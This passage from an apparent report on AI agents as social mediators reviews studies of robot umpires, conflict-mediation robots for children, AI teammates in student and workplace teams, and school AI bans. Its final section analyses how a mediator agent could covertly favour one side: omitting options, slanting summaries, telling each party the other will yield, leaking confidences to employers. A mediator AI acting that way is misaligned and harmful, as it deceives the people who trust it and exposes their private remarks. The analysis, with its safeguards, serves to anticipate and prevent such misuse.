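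*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game, and that 54% succeeded, which is about 2.3 corrected calls per game. Players challenge only calls that they think are mistaken, so the 54% rate does not mean that umpires get half of all calls wrong. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time and batters 49%. Batters who felt wronged enough to risk a challenge were therefore wrong about half the time, which is a good argument for measuring pitches.

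Ejections fell in the same season. The most detailed count is by Grab Some Pine's *Ejections fell in baseball's first challenge season, except in the Giants dugout* (2026), a blog post based on the league's box scores:

| Ejected by | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate umpire | 139 | 60 | −79 |
| Base umpires | 34 | 61 | +27 |
| All umpires | 173 | 121 | −52 |

Other ejection counts differ. MLB's official total for 2025 was 161, including 99 over balls and strikes, according to Associated Press' *Even with robot umpires, MLB managers will find reasons to argue* (2026). The umpiring site Close Call Sports (2025) had counted 174 by September 27 of that year. Close Call Sports (2026) recorded its 121st ejection of the 2026 season on September 25, with two days left to play. Comparing the site's 121 with MLB's 161 would give a fall of 25%, while comparing it with the site's own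 174 would give 30%.

Ejections were also falling before the system arrived. MLB's official total dropped 15%, from 189 in 2024 to 161 in 2025, and the former manager Jim Leyland told the Associated Press that video replay had been reducing managers' ejections for some time. One season of data without a control group isn't enough to separate the new system's effect from that trend or from ordinary variation. But the system probably prevented some arguments, because the fall in 2026 was about twice as steep and came entirely from ejections by plate umpires, who make the calls that players can now challenge.

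Grab Some Pine attributes the rise in ejections by base umpires to some arguments shifting to calls that nobody can challenge, such as whether a batter who stopped his bat partway had swung. This is plausible, but the table sorts ejections by umpire, not by the subject of the argument.

The challenges also caused new arguments. On the first weekend of the season, Minnesota manager Derek Shelton protested when a pitcher's challenge turned a ball into a strike, and the umpire ejected him. CBS News' *Ejection of Minnesota Twins manager shows technology won't take emotions out* reports that Shelton complained the pitcher had tapped his cap too late. Players have roughly two seconds to challenge. Close Call Sports put the pitch less than an inch inside the zone. The cameras could settle where the ball went, but a human still had to judge whether the request came in time, so what team research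 calls a task conflict had become a process conflict. Later in the season, umpires ejected several people in disputes over challenges that the umpires had refused to allow. In one July case, Close Call Sports judged that the umpire had called the strike correctly but was wrong to deny the challenge.

Being corrected in public can also hurt. "Nobody likes to be humiliated in front of 30,000, 40,000 people," the former umpire Richie Garcia said in the Associated Press's *Ex-ump Richie Garcia worries current umps will be embarrassed*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Through MLB's first weekend, Salvador Perez and the Royals are ABS winners* (2026) reported that in one game that weekend, players challenged eight of umpire C.B. Bucknor's calls and the system overturned six. The correct calls were fairer to the players, but there is no reason to think they improved anyone's relationship with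 Bucknor. People can resent each other without shouting, so ejection counts cannot show whether relationships improved.

Baseball could let a machine call balls and strikes because the strike zone has a written definition, cameras can measure it, and each call is needed within seconds. Part of Nadia and Ellie's quarrel is also a question of fact, since match video could show whether Ellie was out of position for the two goals. If she was, Nadia would have proof, but showing it to the whole team would humiliate Ellie again. If a midfielder had left the gap, Nadia would still need to apologize to Ellie herself. In either case, Nadia would still have lost her place and might not know why. Dan could go through the clip with Ellie alone, as coaching, and then tell Nadia in person how he chose the team.

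## Group work and quarrels in schools

Two four-year-olds who both want the only ice-cream cone in a toy set have a simpler quarrel than Nadia and Ellie's. An adult can end it in seconds by deciding who gets the cone. But a school also wants the children to learn to settle quarrels without an adult and, a few years later, to work in groups. An agent that is good at stopping quarrels may not help with these aims and could even hinder them.

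### A robot that interrupts quarrels over toys

Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018), in *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, staged this kind of quarrel. They had 32 pairs of children aged three to six play for 50 minutes with toys that had only one of some key piece, such as the controller for a remote-controlled car. A small yellow robot called Keepon sat on the table and told every pair when to change activities. For some randomly chosen pairs, it also stepped in when both children wanted the same thing.

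Keepon's interventions followed steps from a school programme called Teaching Students to be Peacemakers:

1. It makes a whistling noise and says, "Stop. I see a conflict happening."
2. It encourages the children to tell each other what they want or how they feel.
3. It asks them for a way in which everyone could get what they want.
4. If they have no idea, it suggests one.

*How a Social Robot Helped Kids Fight Less* (Travers, 2018) reports that children were about four times as likely to resolve a conflict constructively, such as by taking turns, trading or playing together, when the robot Keepon intervened. Children left to themselves tend to end up with a clear winner and loser. All the pairs had a robot at the table, so its novelty can't explain the difference. But a teacher who interrupted the children and asked the same questions might have done as well, and the experiment did not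 compare the robot with an adult.

Shen and colleagues concluded that the robot's key function was to flag the start of a conflict, but a person did this part of the work. The robot, Keepon, had cameras in its eyes and a microphone in its nose, and an operator in another room controlled it (a "Wizard-of-Oz" setup). *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) argues that robots can handle a fixed protocol more easily than free conversation, but that the timing and pacing still need work. Two children at one table are also much easier to follow than 25 in a classroom.

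The staged quarrels had an obvious fair solution, since children can take turns with a toy. If three girls tell a fourth that she can't play with them, there is nothing to take turns with, and a whistle would draw the whole room's attention to her. The children in the experiment also came mostly from middle- and high-income homes. The researchers thought children with less exposure to lessons about conflict might need a different approach.

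### Letting the child be the mediator

Many American schools use peer mediation, in which pupils help other pupils resolve their conflicts. An artificial mediator would take over the job those pupils learn from. Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues avoided this by having a child mediate quarrels between robots (*Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution to Elementary School Students*, 2025).

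The robots, Nova and Dali, are small and have crocheted covers. Dali is upset that Nova has been playing with Andrea, who has always been mean to Dali. The child acts as the mediator, reading lines from a tablet and filling some gaps by choosing from three options. After a wrong choice, the child gets a hint. Nova and Dali finally agree to stop being friends but to treat each other with respect. This is a sensible lesson, because a mediator can end a quarrel without restoring the friendship.

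Twelve pupils aged 9 to 11 completed the study. Six did the role-play with the robots, and six had only the voices and pictures on the tablet. The role-play took eight to ten minutes on average. Both groups improved by an average of 0.2 questions on a five-question quiz about peer mediation, which is no evidence that either version taught them anything.

Eleven pupils said the activity made them feel better about themselves. But on a questionnaire about how well they thought they behaved, scored from 1 to 4, the average fell by 0.5 points in the robot group and rose by 0.1 in the tablet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The robots may not have caused the fall, because the robot group started higher, at 3.1 against 2.4, and unusually high scores tend to drop when people answer a second time. The pupils' positive answers about the activity are also weak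 evidence, since Shrestha and colleagues suspect that some pupils chose the answers they thought adults expected.

The researchers used a fixed script to keep pupils safe. A language model playing an angry child could come up with a cruel insult or approve of a bad answer, and no teacher could check its lines beforehand. But a fixed script only lets pupils practise recognising a good reply, which is easier than thinking of one while somebody is shouting. It also favours good readers. Many pupils read their lines aloud slowly, and the researchers excluded the only third-grader because the child needed so much help with the text.

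In Rehearsal, a system that Shaikh and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model plays the opponent in a conflict, offers the user possible replies and gives feedback on the one the user picks. Shrestha and colleagues report that practice with it doubled the use of cooperative strategies. This is more convincing than a quiz score, because participants had to apply what they had learned to a conflict with a live person, without help from the software. They were adults, though, so the result is little evidence of whether a nine-year-old could safely practise with such an opponent.

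### Helping a group to work together

In group work, an agent can ask one pupil to explain an answer and another to say whether she agrees and why, as teachers do. The exercise is meant to help every pupil learn, and the group's result is a poor measure of whether it did.

Suppose three pupils working with an agent score 9 out of 10 on a joint worksheet, and three working without one score 7. The next day, all six take a similar test alone. The pupils who had the agent score 9, 4 and 3, an average of 5.3, and the others score 7, 6 and 6, an average of 6.3. The agent may have helped the strongest pupil finish the worksheet while the other two copied.

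Strohkorb, Fukuto and colleagues (2016) had a robot ask questions during pauses in a collaborative game played by pairs of children. The robot asked some pairs about the task, asked others questions meant to strengthen their relationship, and asked the rest nothing. The pairs asked about the task scored highest. This fits the evidence that feedback works better when it directs attention to the work, but the game score does not measure what either child could do alone afterwards.

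A school that wants to know whether an agent helps pupils learn should test them individually before the project and again some weeks after it. It should also give some groups the agent's questions on a printed card instead. Written instructions provided a fair part of the benefit in Han and Martelaro's experiment with design students, and a card doesn't record anyone.

Test scores also don't show whether a child is being left out. Children can favour their own group from the age of five, as Gillet, van den Bos and Leite note in *A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children*. Their robot measures how much the children are collaborating and adapts to it, partly to help children who have recently arrived in a country. An agent with this aim needs a measure of success other than test scores, such as whether the other children still include the newcomer after it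 has gone.

With older students, an agent can work in the team's chat. Spritz, the agent that 12 university students tried during a scripted disagreement, did so in four teams of three. One member of each team spoke for technology, one for business and one for design, and together they had 15 minutes to divide ten points among fixing defects, improving the pitch and interviewing users. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* describes how the agent worked:

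1. After each message, a language model reads the last ten and gives two scores from 0 to 1. One is for members using the same word in different senses, and the other is for goals that conflict.
2. If either score reaches 0.7, Spritz pauses the discussion and questions each member privately. If both do, it deals with the misunderstanding first.
3. It posts a summary of the members' views in the shared channel, without names.

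Leaving out names protects people less than it seems to. If only one person in a team of three speaks for design, the others know who wants more user interviews.

Students called Spritz a "secretary" and a "listener" and saw it as neutral, which they valued. One said its private questions exposed gaps in her reasoning and strengthened the arguments for her position. A member who returns to the team with better arguments may be easier to understand or harder to persuade, but the researchers did not analyse the team discussions to find out which.

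When the students doubted the neutrality of an agent that guides a team, they were imagining future roles, not describing anything Spritz had done. They expected an agent that translated between fields to stay fairly neutral. One student pointed out that in a deadlock, members could dismiss an agent's judgement as "not understanding the situation". Another said that a team member has to take responsibility for a decision, and that an AI can't.

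### When the professor gets the log

Ren, Cabangoh and Li (2026), in *Educational AI Agent for Student Team Interactions and Analysis*, propose an agent for student teams that would also report to their professor. It is meant to catch conflicts early, which instructors with many teams often can't do. The paper outlines a plan for testing it but gives no results.

The software would store all of a team's conversations and score how positive or negative the wording is, to estimate whether members are satisfied. If a team scored zero or less, the software would rate its conversations on five aspects of teamwork, such as contributing to the work and keeping the team on track. It would then email the professor the conversations, with any low ratings highlighted.

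Sentiment is a poor way to choose which teams to examine. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1. One team writes four blunt objections to a faulty bridge calculation, which score −0.3 each, and two messages of thanks, which score 0.5 each. Its average is

(4 × −0.3 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 = −0.03

so the software examines it. Another team writes "Looks great!" under the same calculation and passes. The software has picked out the team that found the mistake.

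Because of the email, a student who asks a silly question or complains about the course in the chat does so in front of the person who marks her. Once students realise this, they will probably argue in another app and leave only polite messages for the agent, which will then report that all is well. The EU's ban on inferring emotions in education probably wouldn't prevent this, since the software reads only text.

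The agent could offer most of the same help without the log. It could show its summary to the team first and ask whether they want help. If they do, the agent would tell a tutor who doesn't mark their work only that team 4 would like a meeting. A student who is being bullied also needs a private way to reach that tutor, because she may not want to ask in front of the team.

### Consent, trust and practice in childhood

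As with young athletes, a parent's consent isn't enough. Shrestha and colleagues asked the pupils themselves after the parents had agreed, and two of the 18 said no. Those refusals were easy to respect because each child took part alone. A robot at a table of four hears every child, so if one refuses, either the robot or that child has to move. The teacher should have an equally attractive activity ready elsewhere and shouldn't announce who declined.

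Children may also trust machines more than adults do. *Children conform, adults resist* (2018) reports results from a classic conformity test, in which people make a visual judgement after others have given an obviously wrong answer. Adults went along with other people but resisted a group of robots, while children conformed to the robots. Accepting a wrong answer about a picture differs from accepting an unfair settlement, and most classrooms would have one agent instead of a group. Still, the students who tried Spritz could imagine ignoring an AI's judgement, but a six-year-old may not realise that she can. An agent for young children should ask for their ideas before it offers its own, as Keepon did, and an adult should be there to notice when a child gives in too easily.

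Settling small quarrels also gives children practice for larger ones. Travers reports that some children in Keepon's sessions learned to go back to the robot for help and then settled their disagreements faster. They may have learned the procedure, or just learned to fetch the robot. A 50-minute session can't show whether children who play with Keepon for a year would settle more quarrels by themselves or fewer.

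A teacher can reduce the risk of dependence by withdrawing the agent's help gradually. For the first few weeks, the agent might go through all the questions. Later it would only signal that it has detected a conflict. After that it would stay silent unless a child asked for it, while an adult watched for anyone getting hurt. The teacher should also switch it off for a day now and then to see how the children manage.

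### The bans in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States barred many of their pupils from using generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium for preschool through 8th grade, covering nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of the district's total. High schools may try five approved tools, none of them designed for settling quarrels, in a limited number of classes. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade.

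Los Angeles went further and applied its moratorium to all grades, about 378,000 pupils (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Senior administrators made the decision without a school board vote, and some board members learned of it at a committee meeting (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). The moratorium applies to devices the district owns. The district had no policy yet for pupils' own devices, so two pupils who consult a chatbot about their quarrel on their own phones may not be breaking any rule.

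Teachers in both cities may still use AI. But New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* forbids staff to use it for grading or for monitoring behaviour, and reserves counselling and crisis intervention for qualified people. For agents that deal with groups of pupils, the rules probably work out like this:

| Agent | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that mediates between pupils | Barred through 8th grade; not among the approved high-school tools | Barred on district devices |
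| A robot with a fixed script, such as Nova or Dali | Outside the AI ban, but needs approval for data privacy and security | Outside the AI ban |
| Software that scores pupils' chats and alerts the teacher | Barred if it uses AI to monitor behaviour | Not clearly covered, since the ban concerns use by pupils |
| A language model that helps a teacher write a role-play | Allowed if the district has approved the tool | Allowed |

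The bans came from parents' concern about technology in schools and were not based on trials of artificial mediators. Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need to build relationships and "wrestle with tough problems on their own". That argument applies to quarrels at least as well as to maths problems, but it is a weaker objection to a robot that makes the child do the mediating.

Enforcement will be hard because software companies are building generative AI into many of the tools that schools already use. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, considers it very difficult to keep out. A software update could add an AI facilitator to pupils' shared documents, so somebody has to check the settings after each update.

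The rules may also change soon. Both districts banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were reconsidering within months. New York expects recommendations from a coalition of pupils, parents, staff and experts in April 2027, and Los Angeles plans to survey parents, pupils and staff, according to *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (Yu, 2026). Meanwhile, a teacher in either city can have a language model draft another quarrel for Nova and Dali. The teacher can then correct the draft and let two pupils act it out while a third mediates.

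## How an agent's presence changes relations among group members

Pupils who act out a quarrel by themselves can talk only to one another. When an agent joins a group, members can also talk to the agent, and they may give it some of the attention they used to give each other. The agent can therefore change how people treat one another even if it works exactly as its designers intended.

Most of the evidence comes from AI teammates, which share the group's task and take positions on the answer. A mediator shouldn't take a position on which chapter Priya, Tom and Marta cut. But like a teammate, it takes up time in the conversation, has a tone and addresses some people more than others. Findings about these behaviors probably apply to mediators too, though findings about the quality of an AI teammate's ideas mostly don't.

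### Less talk between the people

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat. The AI, a small Google model playing a team member, wrote more than anyone else, but its messages contained the least new information. The consultant Graffius (2026) describes the experiment and its limits in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*.

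Students in the teams with an AI responded less to one another, felt a weaker sense of belonging and thought they had lower status. These differences appeared almost as soon as the conversation began. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued the students felt. This last result is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't vary how much the AI wrote. Students who felt ignored may have written less, leaving the AI with a larger share of the chat.

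Part of the drop in responses may occur simply because the AI writes many of the messages. Suppose it writes 24 of 60 messages and two students write 18 each. A student who replies to messages without caring who wrote them will send only 18 of every 42 replies, or 43%, to the other student. In a team of three students, all her replies would go to people. Her teammate may therefore get fewer replies even if she likes that teammate as much as before.

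The researchers used measures per student to account for the different numbers of people in the teams. But Graffius points out that two people also behave differently from three. A third set of teams, with two students and no AI, would have helped to separate the effect of adding an AI from the effect of removing a person.

RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* reports a similar result from brainstorming teams that gained either a person or an AI as a third member. Teams with the AI were less cohesive, and their members identified with them less. Here too, the AI took a place that a person might have had. A mediator in Priya's team would join the three people without replacing anyone, so these experiments may overstate the harm it would do. The charity experiment did add a facilitator to three people, and they took about one fewer turn per discussion.

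People may also turn to an agent because it is easier to talk to. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people discussed ethical questions in groups that included several language-model agents. They felt less social pressure and said they could express their opinions more honestly. But they often directed their questions and criticisms at the agents instead of each other, even though they valued the human contributions more. Priya might likewise find it easier to tell an agent that Tom's plan is unrealistic, and Tom might then never hear it from her.

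Attention doesn't always shift to the agent, however. In the human–AI teams that *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) analysed, members took up people's ideas more than the AI's. Words were distributed more unevenly than in all-human teams, but turns were not.

An agent can also influence the words people use with each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI affected what people paid attention to, their shared language and their social cohesion. In one experiment, 20 teams solved a puzzle with a voice assistant that gave either helpful or misleading information. Teams picked up the assistant's terms even when they recognised it was unhelpful and did not trust it.

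This finding matters more for a mediator than for most teammates, because a mediator's job includes putting a dispute into words. If its summary refers to "Marta's outline problem", the three may keep using that name, which blames Marta. "When we announce outline changes" would be a safer heading.

### A supportive or a contrarian member

An AI's tone can affect a group even when people don't know it is an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 905 people recruited online, who chatted by text in groups of three for ten minutes. Each group ranked items for surviving a plane crash in winter, discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. In some groups, one or two members were language models with names such as Kevin and Stuart. The researchers instructed each model to be either supportive or contrarian, and told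 participants about the AI only at the end.

Participants could hardly tell their AI teammates from their human ones. They identified 31% of the AI teammates as AI, but also mistook 28% of the human teammates for AI.

People in groups with one contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on psychological safety than people in all-human groups, and outside raters judged their discussions 0.86 lower in quality. With one supportive AI, discussion quality was 0.59 higher than in all-human groups, but psychological safety did not differ significantly. The effects on overall satisfaction with the team were not statistically significant.

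Part of the gain with a supportive AI may reflect how well the AI wrote, because the raters scored the chat transcripts, apparently including the AI's own messages. The published statistics also seem to come from comparisons within just one of the three tasks, since they fit a sample of about 65 groups and the study had 572. The average effect over all three tasks could be smaller.

In the survival task, however, people who had talked with one contrarian AI improved their own rankings more than people from all-human groups did. Disagreement can evidently help people find a correct answer while making them less comfortable with the group. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar experiment with undisclosed AI members, in which a contrarian lowered psychological safety and satisfaction without improving creative work. The paper recommends limiting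 how often and how strongly an AI criticises, and following criticism with an acknowledgement or a summary.

A mediator often has to challenge people, for instance when Tom says that Marta "never" announces anything, but it can usually do this in private. An agent that is clearly labelled as an AI and objects only on request may also do less damage than a teammate who seems to disagree with everything. No group in Yan and colleagues' experiment knew about the AI, so we can't tell from it how much a label would help.

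### Better feelings at Procter & Gamble

A large field experiment had more positive results. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) had employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spend a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The journal version, which appeared online in June 2026, covers 791 professionals. They worked either alone or in pairs of one research and one commercial specialist, and either with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4.

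The table shows how many standard deviations each arrangement differs from one person working alone without AI. The measure of positive emotions is the change in people's enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task.

| | Quality of the solution | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 |

Pairs with AI also reported less anxiety, frustration and distress than people working alone without it, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for experience and other personal characteristics. The pairs with AI did not produce significantly better solutions than the pairs without it.

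The AI also helped people think beyond their own speciality. Among people working alone without it, research specialists tended to propose technical ideas and commercial specialists market-oriented ones, but this difference largely disappeared among those who used it. Among pairs without AI, the solutions fell into a technical cluster and a commercial cluster, perhaps because the more influential partner's view won. Pairs with AI produced a more even mix, which *The Cybernetic Teammate* interprets as a sign that AI reduces dominance within teams.

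That would be an improvement in relations, but the evidence is weak. The pairs without AI scored 0.564 on the statistic used to detect two clusters, barely above the 0.555 of a flat distribution. The researchers also inferred dominance from the finished solutions, and a proposal may be balanced because both partners contributed or because the chatbot wrote it.

### Why the findings differ

| | *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* | Yan and colleagues | *The Cybernetic Teammate* |
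|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two people and an AI with three people | One or two people and AI with three people | Two people and an AI with two people |
| When the AI wrote | Unprompted, and more than any student | Unprompted, about 12 times in ten minutes | When someone prompted it |
| Task | A moral dilemma | A ranking, a dilemma or a film plot | A product idea |
| Main social measures | Responses to one another, belonging, status | Psychological safety, discussion quality | Each person's own emotions |

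The experiments measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Participants at Procter & Gamble didn't rate how well they got on with their partner, and a person can be excited about a new tool after barely listening to a colleague. People in the AI groups had also just received an hour's training with the chatbot, in a programme they had joined to learn about AI, which may have added to their enthusiasm.

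Control over the AI probably matters as well. The Procter & Gamble chatbot responded only when prompted, so the two partners could talk without it for as long as they liked. They also knew it was an AI, whereas participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment who felt attacked by "Kevin" probably thought he was a person. The tasks may have added to the difference, since people discussing a moral dilemma want others to take their opinions seriously, while a pair designing a product mainly needs a good proposal by the end of the day.

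Of the three, only the Procter & Gamble experiment kept the number of people the same with and without AI. A mediator added to an existing team is like that chatbot in that it doesn't replace anyone. But a mediator that speaks whenever it detects a problem is more like the talkative teammate, which is another reason to have the agent speak mainly when someone asks it to.

### When an agent favours someone

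An agent in a group has to divide its help and attention among the members. Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, tested how an uneven split affects relations, using an industrial robot arm with no face or voice. Sixty-two pairs each built a tower from 20 wooden blocks, which the arm handed out one at a time. Each person could place only the blocks they received. In about half the pairs, each person got ten blocks, and in the rest, one person got 13 and the other seven.

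The unequal pairs were less satisfied with their relationship than the equal pairs, averaging 5.65 versus 6.16 on a seven-point scale. This difference of 0.73 standard deviations is fairly large, given that the arm only moved blocks. Tower height did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Money may explain some of the effect. Every pair earned an $8 bonus, which equal pairs split evenly, while in unequal pairs one person got $6 and the other $2. This 75/25 split was more unequal than the 65/35 split of the blocks, and people received the money just before rating their relationship. The researchers also averaged the two partners' ratings, so the result doesn't show whether the disadvantaged person was unhappy, the favoured one was embarrassed, or both.

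A recorded scene from the experiment suggests that both can happen. A woman holds out her hand for the next block, but the arm gives it to her partner, leaving her out for that turn. She pulls her hand back with a tense expression and he looks uncomfortable. Then they smile at each other to get over the awkward moment.

Participants also invented reasons for the robot's choices. One believed that the robot had picked her for many of the blocks because she handled them gently. The researchers had fixed the order beforehand, and a person controlled the arm from another room. If people interpret a fixed sequence of blocks as a judgement of their ability, they will probably interpret an agent's repeated requests for one member's opinion the same way. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which a robot changed a person's role in a group just by looking at them more.

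Treating everyone equally can also lower a group's performance. In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how people respond when a human or an AI decides who gets how much, using a two-player version of Tetris. Bowyer reports in *AI in Tetris Game Alters Player Perception and Performance* that equal turns led to a lower average score than unequal ones. Claure's explanation is that a team does better when a strong player gets most of the blocks, and that someone who gets 90% of the turns eventually improves. A manager who judges an agent only by output could therefore end up with one that gives all the interesting work to the person who is already best at it.

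An agent that mediates a group chooses whom to invite to speak, whom to credit in summaries and whom to talk to privately. It can't always treat members equally, because some may need more invitations to speak than others. Members may then suspect that the agent prefers the people it invites more often, or that it considers them weak. The agent can avoid some of this suspicion by following a rule that everyone knows, such as inviting anyone who hasn't spoken by the halfway point.

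### Friendly words that somebody else wrote

Many email and chat programs suggest short replies that the user can send with one click. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues tested such suggestions with pairs of people talking by text. People who had the suggestions used more positive language, and their partners felt closer to them and found them more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using suggested replies judged that partner more harshly. Yan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that suspicion of AI authorship can reduce satisfaction even when communication improves.

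The researchers measured suspicion but did not induce it, so some participants may have disliked their partner first and then suspected them of using AI. Suspicion that follows dislike would be just as troublesome in a quarrel. If Marta already distrusts Tom and knows that the agent offers draft replies, she may dismiss his sincere apology as the agent's work, and Tom can hardly prove that he wrote it himself.

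Unlike strangers who meet once in an experiment, colleagues know how each other write, so they would probably notice that Tom hadn't written "I truly appreciate your perspective" himself. For anything personal, the agent should ask Tom what he regrets and let him say it in his own words, even if clumsily. Suggested wording does less harm in routine messages, such as a note that section 4 is ready, because nobody reads those for signs of sincerity.

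### Five weeks with the same agent

Relations take time to develop, but most experiments with AI in groups last only minutes. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions with an agent named Alex Ivy, each including about ten minutes of team chat. The agent challenged quick agreement in nine teams. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions that nobody had acknowledged, without proposing solutions. This supportive version is closer to an artificial social mediator than any other AI teammate in this section.

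Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams with the supportive agent rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the last session. The ratings covered whether members combined their ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. In students' spoken reflections, positive words also became more common in the supportive agent's teams, and eventually more common than in the other teams. A one-session trial would have missed these changes and made the supportive agent look worse on every measure.

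The agent may have slowly taught these teams to include everyone. But teams that found their agent less helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.64), so the students may instead have bonded over their annoyance with it. There were too few teams to separate this from the effect of the agent's role.

There are other reasons for doubt. All 17 teams had an agent, so we can't tell whether teams would have done better without one. The researchers revised both versions of the agent after the first session, which may have helped the supportive one more. They also tested the pattern on the same data in which they had noticed it, so they call their tests robustness checks and leave confirmation to a future study.

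Students rated each agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, and participants in the charity experiment similarly preferred the wordier facilitators. This makes it harder for designers to decide how much an agent should write, because *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* linked a talkative AI to students feeling less valued.

### Losing the habit of settling things

If an agent smooths over every disagreement, group members may get worse at handling disagreements themselves. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out that people who work together have to build rapport, support each other and repair conflicts, but don't have to do this with an AI partner. Someone who spends most of the day working with AI therefore gets less practice. Akinmolayan Taiwo, in *Is AI quietly eroding the social core of student teamwork?*, raises a similar concern about university group work,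 which is supposed to teach communication and collaboration. Both sources argue about what might happen, and neither measures a loss of skill.

Some experiments found signs that people leave part of the work to the machine. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration*, the AI members did most of the challenging of other people's ideas. At Procter & Gamble, pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, while people with AI, whether alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. The robot described earlier, which encouraged an outsider, led the insiders to show that person fewer signs of listening. These results don't show a lasting loss, since people may behave as before once the machine is gone.

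An agent could also have the opposite effect. If it regularly asks whether everyone has had a say, Tom may start asking this himself. Switching the agent off now and then could show which is happening, but only after months of use. In *Out of sync*, the agent was there for every session, and the four sessions in the main analysis total only about 40 minutes of conversation per team. Nixon and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 62 studies of people learning with AI, most of which tested a single intervention. They leave open whether their teams' improvement would last without the agent.

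## Manipulation and partiality by the mediator or those who control it

An agent can change how colleagues treat one another, either by accident or because whoever controls it wants it to. Suppose Tom and Marta have quarrelled about the outline again, and the agent talks with each member of the team in private. Tom admits that a day's notice would satisfy him, although he has been demanding a veto. Marta mentions that she has applied for another job. Priya says that she and two colleagues are talking to a union about overtime. Only the agent now has all of this information, and its next summary will affect what the three think of one another.

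People confide in a mediator and accept its account of what others said because they believe it takes no side. A mediator needs that trust to achieve much, but the trust also makes the role useful to anyone who wants to influence the group secretly.

### How a mediator can favour one side without lying

Knowing what people want is enough to tilt a settlement. The mediators in Hale and Gratch's refund experiment could see how both sides had divided their 100 points, which helped them look for trades. Take the invented seller from that dispute, who gives 70 points to the removal of the buyer's bad review, and compare two deals without apologies:

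| Deal | Buyer | Invented seller | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, buyer's review withdrawn, seller's review kept | 28.5 | 85 | 113.5 |
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn | 73 | 70 | 143 |

The seller has reason to accept either deal, since walking away scores nothing. A mediator that secretly works for the buyer only has to leave out the partial refund. It can even say truthfully that the full refund is worth more to the buyer and seller combined. An honest mediator might recommend the full refund too, so no one can tell from the recommendation alone whom the mediator serves.

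A mediator can also sway a group through its summaries. "Marta changed the outline on Monday, and Tom lost two days' work" and "The client asked for a change on Monday, and Tom missed Marta's message" could both be accurate, but they blame different people. The charity facilitators may have influenced where money went just by repeating some proposals, though nobody had told them to.

The order of the conversations can also favor one side. If the agent hears Tom first and then asks Marta to respond to his account, she spends her turn defending herself and may never raise her own complaint. The agent could also privately tell each of them that the other is about to give way, and they wouldn't find out that it had told them both the same thing unless they compared messages.

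Passing confidences to a manager is probably the most harmful misuse, and even a summary can reveal who spoke. If two of ten employees work nights, a report that "night staff are unhappy about overtime" points to those two. If one of them has been on leave, it points to the other. An employer could use such reports to find out who complained or who is organising a union. An employee might learn months later that the company won't renew her contract, and never connect this with what she told the agent.

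### Who could misuse it, and what members might notice

| Who | Possible aim | Possible sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer or club | Identify critics or settle complaints cheaply | A manager knows something that a member told only the agent; no proposal ever costs the employer anything | Managers get no transcripts or reports; members can read the agent's instructions |
| One disputant | Win the dispute | The agent adopts that person's wording or changes its view after a long private exchange | Both answer the same questions at similar length; the agent treats what they write as claims, never as instructions |
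| The vendor | Please the paying customer, raise the settlement rate or collect data | The agent presses people to settle, or behaves differently after an update | A contract that bans other uses of the data, requires notice of changes and doesn't tie payment to settlements |
| An intruder | Steal confidences or stir up trouble | Private remarks turn up elsewhere; the agent's log doesn't contain a message that someone received | Short storage, few people with access, and a person whom members can ask about a suspicious message |
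| Nobody (the model's own bias) | None | The agent's response changes when someone exchanges the names or the order | Regular checks of this kind; a human who reviews proposals |

An employer can misuse an agent without any special skill, because the employer usually chooses the product and writes the instructions. Someone with no stake in the team's disputes should therefore control the instructions and keep a dated copy of each version. A works council could do this. The EU's ban on manipulation would seldom help, because its thresholds are so high.

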